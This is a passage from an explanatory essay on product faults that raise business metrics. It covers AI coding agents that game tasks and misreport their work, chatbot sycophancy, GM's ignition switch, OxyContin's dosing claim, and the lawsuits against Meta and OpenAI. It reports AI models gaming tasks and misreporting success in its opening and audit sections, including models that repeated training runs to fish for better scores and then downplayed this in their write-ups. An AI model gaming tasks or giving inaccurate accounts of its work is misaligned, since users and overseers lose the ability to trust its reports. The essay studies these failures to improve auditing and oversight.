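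The same problem appears in research, where nobody can write a test for the right answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training AI models, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

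Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable wrote in its working notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods as more novel than they were. A system that counted finished research projects would have counted both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes this kind of misreporting harder to catch than a false statement that tests have passed.

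### An update that raises completions and reduces finished work

Suppose a company's agent receives 1,000 tasks before an update and 1,000 similar tasks after it. The dashboard shows only the second row of this table.

| All figures invented | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks recorded as completed | 700 | 780 |
| Gamed share of recorded completions | 5% | 20% |
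| Gamed tasks | 35 | 156 |
| Tasks really completed | 665 | 624 |

The completion rate rises from 70% to 78%, while 41 fewer customers get what they asked for. If *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the recorded completion rate and *g* the gamed share of those completions, then

$$\text{real completions} = N \times p \times (1-g)$$

At the new completion rate of 78%, the update does harm if the gamed share exceeds about 15%. The company's dashboard shows *p*, but the company has to investigate to find *g*.

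It could do this by having an experienced engineer audit a random sample of 100 tasks recorded as complete from each version, checking whether the agent did what the customer wanted. On average, the engineer would find 5 gamed tasks in the first sample and 20 in the second. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a fairly small audit is enough to show that something has gone wrong.

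The audit is too small to show that real completions have fallen. The estimated loss would be about 41 tasks, with a margin of error of more than 60 either way. The company would need to check about 300 tasks per version to bring the margin below 41. But a fourfold rise in gaming is reason enough to hold the update without waiting for that larger check.

The quality of the checking matters as much as the number of checks. If the reviewer noticed only half of the gamed tasks, the audit would put the gamed share at 2.5% before the update and 10% after it. Real completions would appear to rise from about 683 to 702, so the harmful update would pass the audit. This is a realistic worry if the company leaves the checking to AI, because the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of gaming on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

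The sample also has to be random. If the engineer looks only at tasks that customers complained about, the audit will miss the cases that nobody has noticed.

### What live products show

Acceptance is the easiest live measure to collect, but it is hard to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version developers finally saved. Developers discard code for many reasons, including a change of mind, so the other 56% was not necessarily faulty, and the code they kept did not necessarily work.

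Developers may also be checking less. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, though developers who used agents did slightly more testing. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause. But if reviewers everywhere are becoming more permissive, acceptance rates can rise without any improvement in the code.

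Later repairs give a better idea of whether accepted work was sound. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may take on different kinds of task, which could account for some of the gap.

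*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found no clear excess of bug fixes after AI-written changes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The study had no data on which files each change touched, so it may have counted many fixes unrelated to the original change.

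Barnett also found that the same agent made about 70% of the follow-up fixes. This distorts a count of completed tasks, because the faulty change and its repair are both counted as successes. The Bing bug similarly raised the number of searches by making people search again.

Developers' complaints are the most direct evidence of false success in real use. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them. Most episodes had no visible resolution. Among those that did, 91% were resolved only after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%.

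Logs like these can't show a false success that nobody noticed. They also leave out cases where developers fixed the code themselves without reporting the problem, so the product's maker may not learn that the agent failed even when the customer knows.

Few vendors, if any, appear to have publicly changed how they count completed tasks in a live product. OpenAI's review concerned benchmarks rather than a live product. Tang and colleagues mention an Anthropic command that analyses a developer's Claude Code sessions, and consider it an early step towards learning from session logs.

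### Why false success is easier to correct than flattery

When a coding agent games a task, ordinary complaints and repairs have a chance to correct the problem, because the customer eventually suffers the consequences and wants to know the truth. If the agent only appeared to fix the payment bug, the shop will keep charging people twice and somebody will complain. A person whose chatbot praised a bad business plan may never get such a clear signal, and may have enjoyed the praise.

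In the disputed cases of false reporting that Yang and colleagues studied, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages, compared with 18% in other sessions. Part of that gap exists because the researchers chose cases in which a user had objected, but the rate was still 31% after they excluded the first objection. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half of the cases took less than six minutes.

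These complaints are also unusually useful to engineers. A user can send the error message or the failed build, and someone else can reproduce the problem. Some users helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code this way in the spring of 2026. A complaint that a chatbot has been too encouraging gives an engineer much less to work with.

A company can check an agent's report against the log of what the agent did, without waiting for complaints. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for false claims. The detector can't identify what the developer wanted if neither the request nor the log mentions it, but it would catch many of the false reports that people now accept on trust.

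The advantage over flattery shrinks when the person who accepts the work isn't the one who has to deal with its faults. For example, an agent tells a user that the work is ready, and the user submits it as a pull request to an open-source project maintained by strangers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged these and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The agent's maker might have recorded each one as a completed task when the user submitted it. Better information is easy to get here, because anyone can see whether a public project merged the change.

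## When a firm gains by leaving a defect unfixed

A company that has found a fault still has to decide whether to repair it. Repairs cost money, and some also reduce sales because the fault was attracting customers or making them buy more.

General Motors took about ten years to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch, even though a better switch would have cost about a dollar a car. The high price of Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin depended on the claim that it lasted 12 hours, so the company insisted that it did, even though relief wore off early in many patients. A flattering chatbot is more like OxyContin than the ignition switch, because engineers can make it less flattering fairly cheaply, but its users may then like it less.

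### When a repair pays for itself

Suppose a company cares only about profit. It gains by repairing a fault if

$$C + L < p \times F + R$$

- *C* is the cost of the repair.
- *L* is the profit the company loses because the repaired product sells less.
- *p* is the chance that a court or regulator holds the company liable if it leaves the fault in place.
- *F* is what the company would then pay in damages, fines and legal costs.
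- *R* is the expected loss of reputation and future custom from leaving the fault, allowing for the chance that customers never find out.

The two faults in this table differ only in whether the repair loses sales.

| All figures invented, money in millions of dollars | Repair only costs money | Repair also loses sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair (*C*) | 20 | 20 |
| Lost profit (*L*) | 0 | 500 |
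| Chance of liability (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty (*F*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost reputation and custom (*R*) | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of repairing | 20 | 520 |
| Expected cost of leaving the fault | 110 | 110 |
| Most profitable choice | Repair it | Leave it |

The company repairs the first fault if the chance of liability is above 1%, but it would repair the second only if that chance were above 51%.

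A metric-positive failure usually belongs in the second column, because the metrics it raises tend to bring in money. *R* may also be close to zero, since customers who like a fault don't leave because of it.

### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's ignition switch let the key slip out of the "Run" position when a driver's knee bumped it or a heavy key ring pulled on it. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

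GM admitted the main facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the ignition switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. The engineer in charge, "tired of the switch from hell", approved it anyway. Drivers soon complained about stalling, a kind of warning that a flattering chatbot rarely prompts.

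Engineers opened an inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005, after finding no solution that was "an acceptable business case". One manager thought GM should fix the problem at any cost, because drivers could suddenly lose power steering and brakes, but didn't persuade the others. Valukas (2014), in the GM-commissioned *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, adds that the company warned its dealers about the stalling in February 2005 but not its customers.

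GM turned down a redesigned key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. According to 2005 emails described in a Reuters report that Firstpost carried, changing the switch would have cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for tooling. A member of Congress cited a lower figure, 57 cents, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015).

GM began the recall in February 2014, and it eventually covered 2.6 million cars with the switch. CNNMoney (2015) reported that a compensation fund paid $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Michigan Public's *GM to pay $900 million to settle criminal case* (2015) lists another $900 million to settle the criminal case, $575 million for other lawsuits and a $35 million fine. These payments total about $2.1 billion, and hundreds of lawsuits were still pending.

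At the 2005 prices, better switches for 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.7 million. Even ignoring damage to its reputation, GM should have paid for them if it saw a 1 in 700 chance of a $2.1 billion bill. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, testified that a fix in 2007 would have cost about $100 million, according to Salon's *GM* (2014). That would still have been worthwhile if the chance was above about 5%. These comparisons are rough, partly because a new switch in 2005 would not have helped the cars GM had already sold. But the bill was so much larger than the cost of a fix that leaving the switch alone looks like a bad decision even for a company that cared only about money.

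The engineers miscalculated because they left out most of the harm the defect could cause. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) explains that those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that the airbags would fail when the key slipped. They saw the stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a fix was worth the cost.

Some GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company took about 20 months to tell the regulator. Employees had also concealed information earlier. In 2005 a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid the regulator's attention. The next year, the engineer who had approved the faulty switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, which confused investigators for years. A company can therefore lower *p* by hiding a fault or by repairing it. The regulator also missed chances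 to act, deciding in 2007 and again in 2010 not to investigate.

The truth came out through a lawsuit by the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt, one of the affected models. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), an investigator for the family took two of the switches apart and compared them. GM's quiet repair became evidence against it, which gives companies another reason to delay repairs, since fixing the current version can help people sue over the old one.

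### OxyContin's twelve-hour claim

Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that one dose relieved pain for 12 hours, twice as long as cheaper generic painkillers, according to MinnPost (2016). A 2016 Los Angeles Times investigation found that Purdue had evidence for more than two decades that the relief often ended early. In the first test on patients, it ended early for about half of them.

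The Los Angeles Times' *Senator calls for investigation of Purdue Pharma following Times story on OxyContin* (2016) restates the main findings that Purdue stuck to its claim about how long the drug's relief lasted partly to protect its revenue, and told doctors who complained to prescribe stronger doses, not more frequent ones. Patients whose relief ended early could go into withdrawal and crave the next pill. Higher doses carry a greater risk of overdose and death.

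Purdue could have told doctors, at little cost, that some patients needed a pill every eight hours. But OxyContin would have lost much of its advantage over generics, and some insurers refused to pay for more than two pills a day, according to CBS News' *Report alleges profit motivated OxyContin's 12-hour claim*. When some doctors began prescribing the drug at shorter intervals, Purdue called its sales staff to special seminars. A 2001 presentation in the Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin Files* shows that company officials were worried about losing business.

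A patient whose OxyContin wore off early could bring in more money than one whose relief lasted, much as a failed search at Bing produced another query. Mukherjee (2016), in *OxyContin's 12-Hour Dosing Claim Attacked In Massive Investigation*, describes pressure on doctors to prescribe higher-dosage pills, which cost more. In a 1996 memo entitled "It's Bonus Time in the Neighborhood", a sales manager told staff to promote the stronger doses.

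Purdue rejected the findings, replying that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved OxyContin as a 12-hour drug and that the company didn't recommend eight-hour dosing because the agency hadn't approved it. This is a fair reason not to advertise an eight-hour schedule, but a weaker reason to answer complaints about duration with stronger pills. An FDA spokeswoman said doctors should understand that patients respond for different lengths of time. Lewis Nelson, a professor of emergency medicine who had advised the agency, doubted that the average doctor would recall the difference between shortening the interval and raising the dose, and wanted the FDA to change the label.

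Purdue faced little legal risk over this particular claim. Lawsuits had questioned the drug's duration about a decade earlier, but none reached a jury. In 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding for trying to play down the risk of addiction. The penalty was $635 million, about 2% of the more than $31 billion that OxyContin had brought in by 2016. That percentage understates the penalty, since the revenue includes nine years of sales after 2007.

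### Making damages match the harm

A company that pays only for the harm in cases it loses will pay too little if it often escapes. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if and only if the company had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm, *H*, divided by the chance of liability. If a company does $1 million of harm in each of five cases and loses only one, it should pay $5 million in that one. Its expected payment is then

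$$p \times \frac{H}{p} = H$$

and it will repair the fault if $C + L < H + R$. In the second column of the earlier table, suppose the $1 billion penalty equals the harm. Since the company has a 10% chance of liability, the court would multiply the damages by ten. The expected cost of leaving the fault would rise from $110 million to $1.01 billion, and the company would repair it.

Calandrillo (2012) uses similar reasoning to criticise the legal rule that a company pays punitive damages only if it behaved outrageously. A company can escape liability by luck as well as by deceit, and in either case it has too little incentive to fix defects. Calandrillo also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can make companies too cautious and raise prices.

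The rule is hard to apply because courts have to estimate how many victims never sued. A large award may also attract publicity and bring more victims to court. The company would then be held liable more often than the court had assumed, and it could pay for the same harm several times over. But a company can't pay more than it has. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over opioids.

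Even perfectly scaled damages won't make a company fix a fault that earns it more than the harm it does. Suppose a misleading claim does $100 million of harm but takes $150 million of profit from honest competitors. The company will pay the damages and keep making the claim, although society would lose little if the honest companies got those sales back. A court can prevent this by taking away the profit as well. GM's $900 million payment was of this general kind, since it was legally a forfeiture of the proceeds of fraud.

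A bigger difficulty with chatbots is that many of the harms may never lead to a successful claim. Someone who loses their savings on a plan that ChatGPT praised would probably struggle to prove that the praise caused the loss. If *p* is zero, so is the expected liability. Meta's penalties in 2026 illustrate what can happen when plaintiffs do win against a product that people keep choosing to use.

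The threat of damages also has to reach the people who can make the repair. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers had warned the company that it might face punitive damages for neglecting the airbag failures. GM settled one such case that year, but its investigation dragged on and it didn't begin the recall for more than two years.

### Why competitors may not expose the flaw

Gabaix and Laibson use a mathematical model in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* to show that a rival can fail to win over a firm's customers by advertising the flaw. One of their examples is the price of ink, which many people don't consider when they buy a printer.

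Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and the maker earns an extra $40 from each customer who buys its overpriced ink. Half the customers don't think about ink and end up buying the maker's. The other half buy a cheaper brand, but finding it takes $10 worth of time and trouble. The maker earns an average of $20 per customer from ink, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to $80.

| Customer's choice (all figures invented) | Printer | Extra cost of ink | Total |
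|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap printer with the maker's ink | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Cheap printer with another brand of ink | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Honest rival's printer with fairly priced ink | $100 | $0 | $100 |

An honest rival could advertise that its printer saves careless customers $20. But once those customers understand the trick, they can save $30 by buying the cheap printer and another brand of ink, so the rival pays to educate them and gains no sales. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". *Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver, 2024) points out that competition can drive profits to zero without ending the exploitation.

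This result depends on informed customers having an easy way to avoid the flaw. Chatbot users partly have one, because a user who learns that a chatbot flatters can ask it to be blunt. A rival that paid for a campaign against flattery might mainly teach people to change a setting on the chatbot they already use. The result also depends on people wanting to avoid the flaw once they know about it, and Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of chatbots suggested that people don't always want to avoid flattery.

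The first company to fix a defect can also lose users to its competitors. If two chatbot makers each have 100 million users and one makes its chatbot less flattering, it might lose 10 million of them to the other. If both make the change, each might lose only the 1 million who give up on chatbots altogether. Both companies might accept losing 1 million users, but neither wants to risk losing 10 million by going first. A rule that applied to both would solve this problem. OpenAI was under this kind of competitive pressure when it issued its "Code Orange" memo.

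The first firm to fix a defect gains an advantage if customers can recognise the improvement and want it. For example, a coding agent that reliably reports when it hasn't finished a task could win customers from one that doesn't.

### Other reasons to repair a fault

Repeat business gives a firm a strong reason to fix a defect when people can tell that the product has failed them, as with Bing's bad results and Facebook's clickbait. But patients in withdrawal also come back for the next pill, and daily visits to a chatbot may be a sign of dependence too.

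Damage to a brand may reduce sales less than one would expect. GM's US sales rose by 5.3% in 2014, the year of the recall, according to Michigan Public. They might have risen further without the scandal, but customers clearly didn't desert GM en masse. Public ridicule did more to make OpenAI act quickly on its flattering update, but subtler flattery would attract less ridicule.

Some employees will push for a repair even when it is bad for business. In 2011 GM's legal department took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the safety investigators because one of its lawyers thought the airbag failures were getting too little attention. The meeting led to an investigation but not a prompt recall. OpenAI gave a favourable A/B test more weight than testers' doubts about the flattering update, so staff probably have more influence when they can measure the fault or block a release.

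Insurers could help by charging careless companies more for liability cover. But an insured company no longer pays the whole penalty, so it has less reason to fix a defect unless its premium reflects the risk. Insurers would also find it easier to price lawsuits over suicides than bad decisions that nobody traces back to a chatbot. The insurers in the OxyContin case were paying for patients' medicine, not covering Purdue's liability, and their two-pill limit made it more profitable for Purdue to keep making its claim.

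Business customers have more power than individuals because they buy in bulk and can test a product before renewing a contract. Their pressure should work best against false success in coding agents, since a business usually suffers when the software it relies on is broken. They are less likely to object to a fault that harms only their own users. A companion app that buys access to another company's model may want the model to keep people talking, and could switch suppliers if the developer made it better at letting conversations end.

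## Correction by the courts: Meta's 2026 verdicts and settlement

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta a day apart over harm to young users. In August, a federal judge approved a settlement with most US states that limits how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Meta would be very unlikely to adopt such a limit because of an A/B test, since the limit is meant to reduce time spent. Nine states have also sued OpenAI, and eight of them cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as a way of increasing engagement.

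### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who sued under the name Kaley, said that features such as automatic scrolling had addicted her to social media and led to anxiety, depression and body image problems. She started using YouTube at six and, according to her lawyer, Instagram at ten. On March 25 the jury decided that Google's YouTube and Meta had been negligent in designing their apps and had failed to warn users of the dangers, as Schulze and Leib (2026) report in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question.

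The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal. Snap and TikTok had already settled with Kaley without admitting wrongdoing.

Meta takes in $4.2 million of revenue about every 11 minutes, so the award itself gave it little reason to change. The case mattered more as a test for others, because similar awards could add up to a large sum. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok face more than 3,000 personal injury claims in the US and about 1,300 lawsuits by school districts. If 3,000 claims each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $18 billion. That is unlikely, because juries will differ and some cases have already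 settled.

US law broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the harm came from the design of the products. This approach suits failures that metrics register as success, because automatic scrolling and notifications are the kind of feature a company keeps when tests show that people use the app more.

### Whether the apps caused the harm

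Meta responded to the verdict by saying teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified that "addiction" was the wrong word, though he accepted that some people have a real problem with spending too much time on the app.

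Meta is right that one person's history can't establish what Instagram does to teenagers in general. Nobody can observe how Kaley's childhood would have gone without it. People who left Instagram before the 2020 US election benefited slightly on average, but that is consistent both with Instagram seriously harming a minority that includes Kaley and with Kaley having become ill anyway.

The states' cases depended less on this question. They alleged that Meta had misled the public about risks it knew of, which a court can examine by comparing the company's public statements with its internal research. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through pretrial discovery.

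Using this research as evidence may discourage other companies from looking for harm, because a company that never surveys its users about compulsive use has no survey to hand over.

### New Mexico's penalties

A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict. New Mexico had accused Meta of breaking the state's consumer protection laws, knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

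A judge in Santa Fe later ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state, which brought the total to $942 million. The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, including limits on young users' time and on push notifications, and compared Meta to a polluting factory. Engagement figures leave out harm to users, just as a factory's sales figures leave out the harm its pollution does to the neighbours.

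### What the settlement requires

The states filed their main case in federal court on October 24, 2023. The trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta had calculated that losing could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, but *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts considered such a sum unlikely, if not impossible.

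PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted, the same day. Meta denied the allegations and did not admit liability, so the settlement contains no finding that Meta harmed anyone.

The main rules for users under 18 are defaults that only a parent can lift. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, from mid-August to mid-June, between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and stop offering teenagers filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

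According to Meta's announcement (2026), the two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, even if a teenager has several accounts. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the overnight block and the school-hours rule. Teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. They will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised, and parents can require both settings.

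Those two options are much weaker than the time limit because a teenager or a parent has to choose them. Time on Instagram fell by 10% when an experiment imposed chronological feeds, and Meta will probably see a much smaller drop from an option that most teenagers may never use.

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. Most of the terms last ten years, about five years longer than the required audits. Meta will also share consenting users' data with a new independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. If the foundation has enough access, it could study harm without depending on Meta's willingness to continue research that is awkward for the company.

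Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in support of the states' position, called the settlement a significant milestone but objected that it lets Meta define harm. In an interview for *Meta reaches $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), he compared the time limit to letting children have two hours of cigarettes a day. His objection has some force, because a time limit reduces how much of the feed teenagers see, but Meta can still fill those two hours with whatever is most likely to keep them scrolling.

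A time limit is easy to check, because an auditor can open a test account and see whether the app stops after two hours. A rule against "harmful ranking" would lead to arguments about what counts. The limit also works without anyone having to determine which posts cause the harm.

### Seventeen or eighteen billion dollars

News reports gave different totals because some left out a separate agreement with Texas. Insurance Journal breaks down the amounts, most of which come from the court filing:

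| Part of the agreement | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| Claims at the centre of the Oakland trial | $16.7 billion |
| Other privacy claims | $459 million |
| Legal fees | $75 million |
| Separate agreement with Texas | About $1 billion |

The first three add up to about $17.2 billion, the maximum that PPC Land reports. Without the legal fees, they total just under $17.2 billion, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives as $17.1 billion. Adding Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, the figure Meta gives.

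Meta may never pay the full amount. It has to pay about 70%, or $12.7 billion, in yearly instalments over ten years. Whether it pays the other $5.3 billion depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Meta seems not to have expected to pay the rest, because it expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what the ten instalments are worth today at an interest rate of 5%.

### Stricter limits if YouTube and TikTok join

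The states will get the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half of the money is tied to each company's payment. Meta's rules will also become stricter if competitors join.

| Term | Meta acting alone | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app |
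| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

The stricter limit changes less than it appears to, because a teenager who divides two hours equally between Facebook and Instagram could carry on as before. One who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day.

Meta argues that it can't protect teenagers on its own because those who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, although Meta has an interest in saying so, since it would like its competitors to face the same restrictions, and the announcement gives no figures for how many would move. A chatbot maker faces the same difficulty if it reduces flattery before its competitors do. Meta told Ortutay and colleagues that some measures, such as the ban on cosmetic surgery filters, made sense whatever other companies did, but that the overnight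 block would work better if other companies had one too.

Oddly, the arrangement makes Meta pay more if its competitors agree to join. That could be a good bargain for Meta if it expects to lose many teenagers to them otherwise, or a cheap promise if it expects them to refuse. YouTube and TikTok have good reasons to refuse, since by joining they would lose money and some of their younger users' time. Neither Google nor TikTok responded to Ortutay and colleagues' requests for comment. The states stand to gain billions from Meta if they can make YouTube and TikTok join.

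### How long it took, and who is left out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Meta's researchers estimate that 12.5% of surveyed users have "problematic use" of Facebook |
| 2021 | The Wall Street Journal reports that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls |
| October 2023 | The states sue |
| 2024 | Meta introduces Teen Accounts, with automatic protections for younger users |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta |
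| August 2026 | The consent judgment makes limits on teenagers' use binding |

About seven years passed between the survey and a binding limit, nearly three of them after the states sued. An 11-year-old who joined Instagram in 2019 was 18 by 2026 and too old for the new protections. The survey covered Facebook users in general, so it wasn't a specific warning about teenagers. Meta made some changes on its own in the meantime, but child-safety advocates and some former employees dismissed many of them as cosmetic.

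The guaranteed payments average about $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Even the full $18 billion is less than five weeks' revenue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" and stayed out of the agreement. Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day, so investors evidently didn't think the company had done badly.

The restrictions may matter more than the money. A company can weigh a fine against the profit from leaving a fault unfixed, but a court order takes away that choice, at least while someone checks that the company obeys it.

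The agreement covers 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It leaves out Florida and New Mexico, though New Mexico has its own court order. It also doesn't cover users in other countries, although governments from Australia to Europe have passed or proposed bans on social media for young people. The new limits don't apply to adults, even those who feel they have lost control over their use, and teenagers who pass as adults could escape them too. Meta has promised better age checks, but Zuckerberg admitted at the Los Angeles trial that age restrictions on Instagram are hard to enforce.

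### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for such conversations to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

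Many similar cases followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California's state courts before adding four more on October 14, 2026. Many of the earlier cases now form a single coordinated proceeding, and the organisation expects the new ones to join it.

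In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

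The states present ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the allegation that ChatGPT's design encouraged people to trust the chatbot and spend more time with it. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August.

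Public information about GPT-4o supports part of this allegation, since OpenAI released the flattering update because of its user figures. But choosing a version for its better figures is different from intending to make a chatbot flatter people, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. The states may not need to prove the flattery was deliberate, because their main claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety.

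These were still allegations in mid-October 2026, and similar claims were pending in nine state courts. The states acted sooner than they had against Meta, but fewer are involved. October's cases involve eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

If the eight cases take as long as the main one against Meta, they will end around August 2029. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a court could be ruling on a model that had been gone for more than three years. An order would have to apply to its replacement, and a ban on flattery would be much harder to write than a two-hour limit. A court could instead require OpenAI to test each new model for sycophancy and let an independent auditor check the results.

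## What set off a fix in each case

Seven years passed between Meta's survey on compulsive use and a binding limit on teenagers' time. OpenAI began after three days to undo the GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The table compares these cases with the others. In it, "first repair" means the first change aimed at the fault, however weak.

| Fault | Figure that rose | Who noticed, and how | Time to first repair | Did the repair hold? |
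|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's search bug | Queries and revenue per user | Microsoft's analysts, from puzzling test results | Not reported | The bug was in an experiment, and Bing made sessions per user a key measure |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Ratings and daily returns | Users, on social media | 3 days | Partly. The restored version also flattered people |
| Claude's disempowering answers | Thumbs-up | Anthropic's researchers, searching real conversations | Unclear | A later model was less sycophantic |
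| Companion apps' clingy goodbyes | Length of chats | Academics, in an outside audit | No known repair | – |
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions | Posts' engagement scores | Staff, from internal data | 1 year for a small cut, 3 years to reach zero | Apparently |
| Facebook's needless notifications | Time spent, at first | Facebook's analysts, in a year-long experiment | Not reported | Unclear. Facebook sent more in January 2024 than in July 2023 |
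| YouTube's borderline videos | Watch time | Employees, in internal warnings | More than 2 years | Largely, by YouTube's own figures |
| Compulsive use of Meta's apps | Time spent and sessions | Meta's researchers, in surveys | 5 years to Teen Accounts, 7 to a binding limit | Too early to tell |
| GPT-5.1's calculator hacking | None known | OpenAI's researchers, from conversation records | About 1 month, with the next model | No. The rate later tripled |
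| ChatGPT's goblins | None known | Users and staff, from odd wording | About 4 months | Not at first. They increased again in GPT-5.5 |
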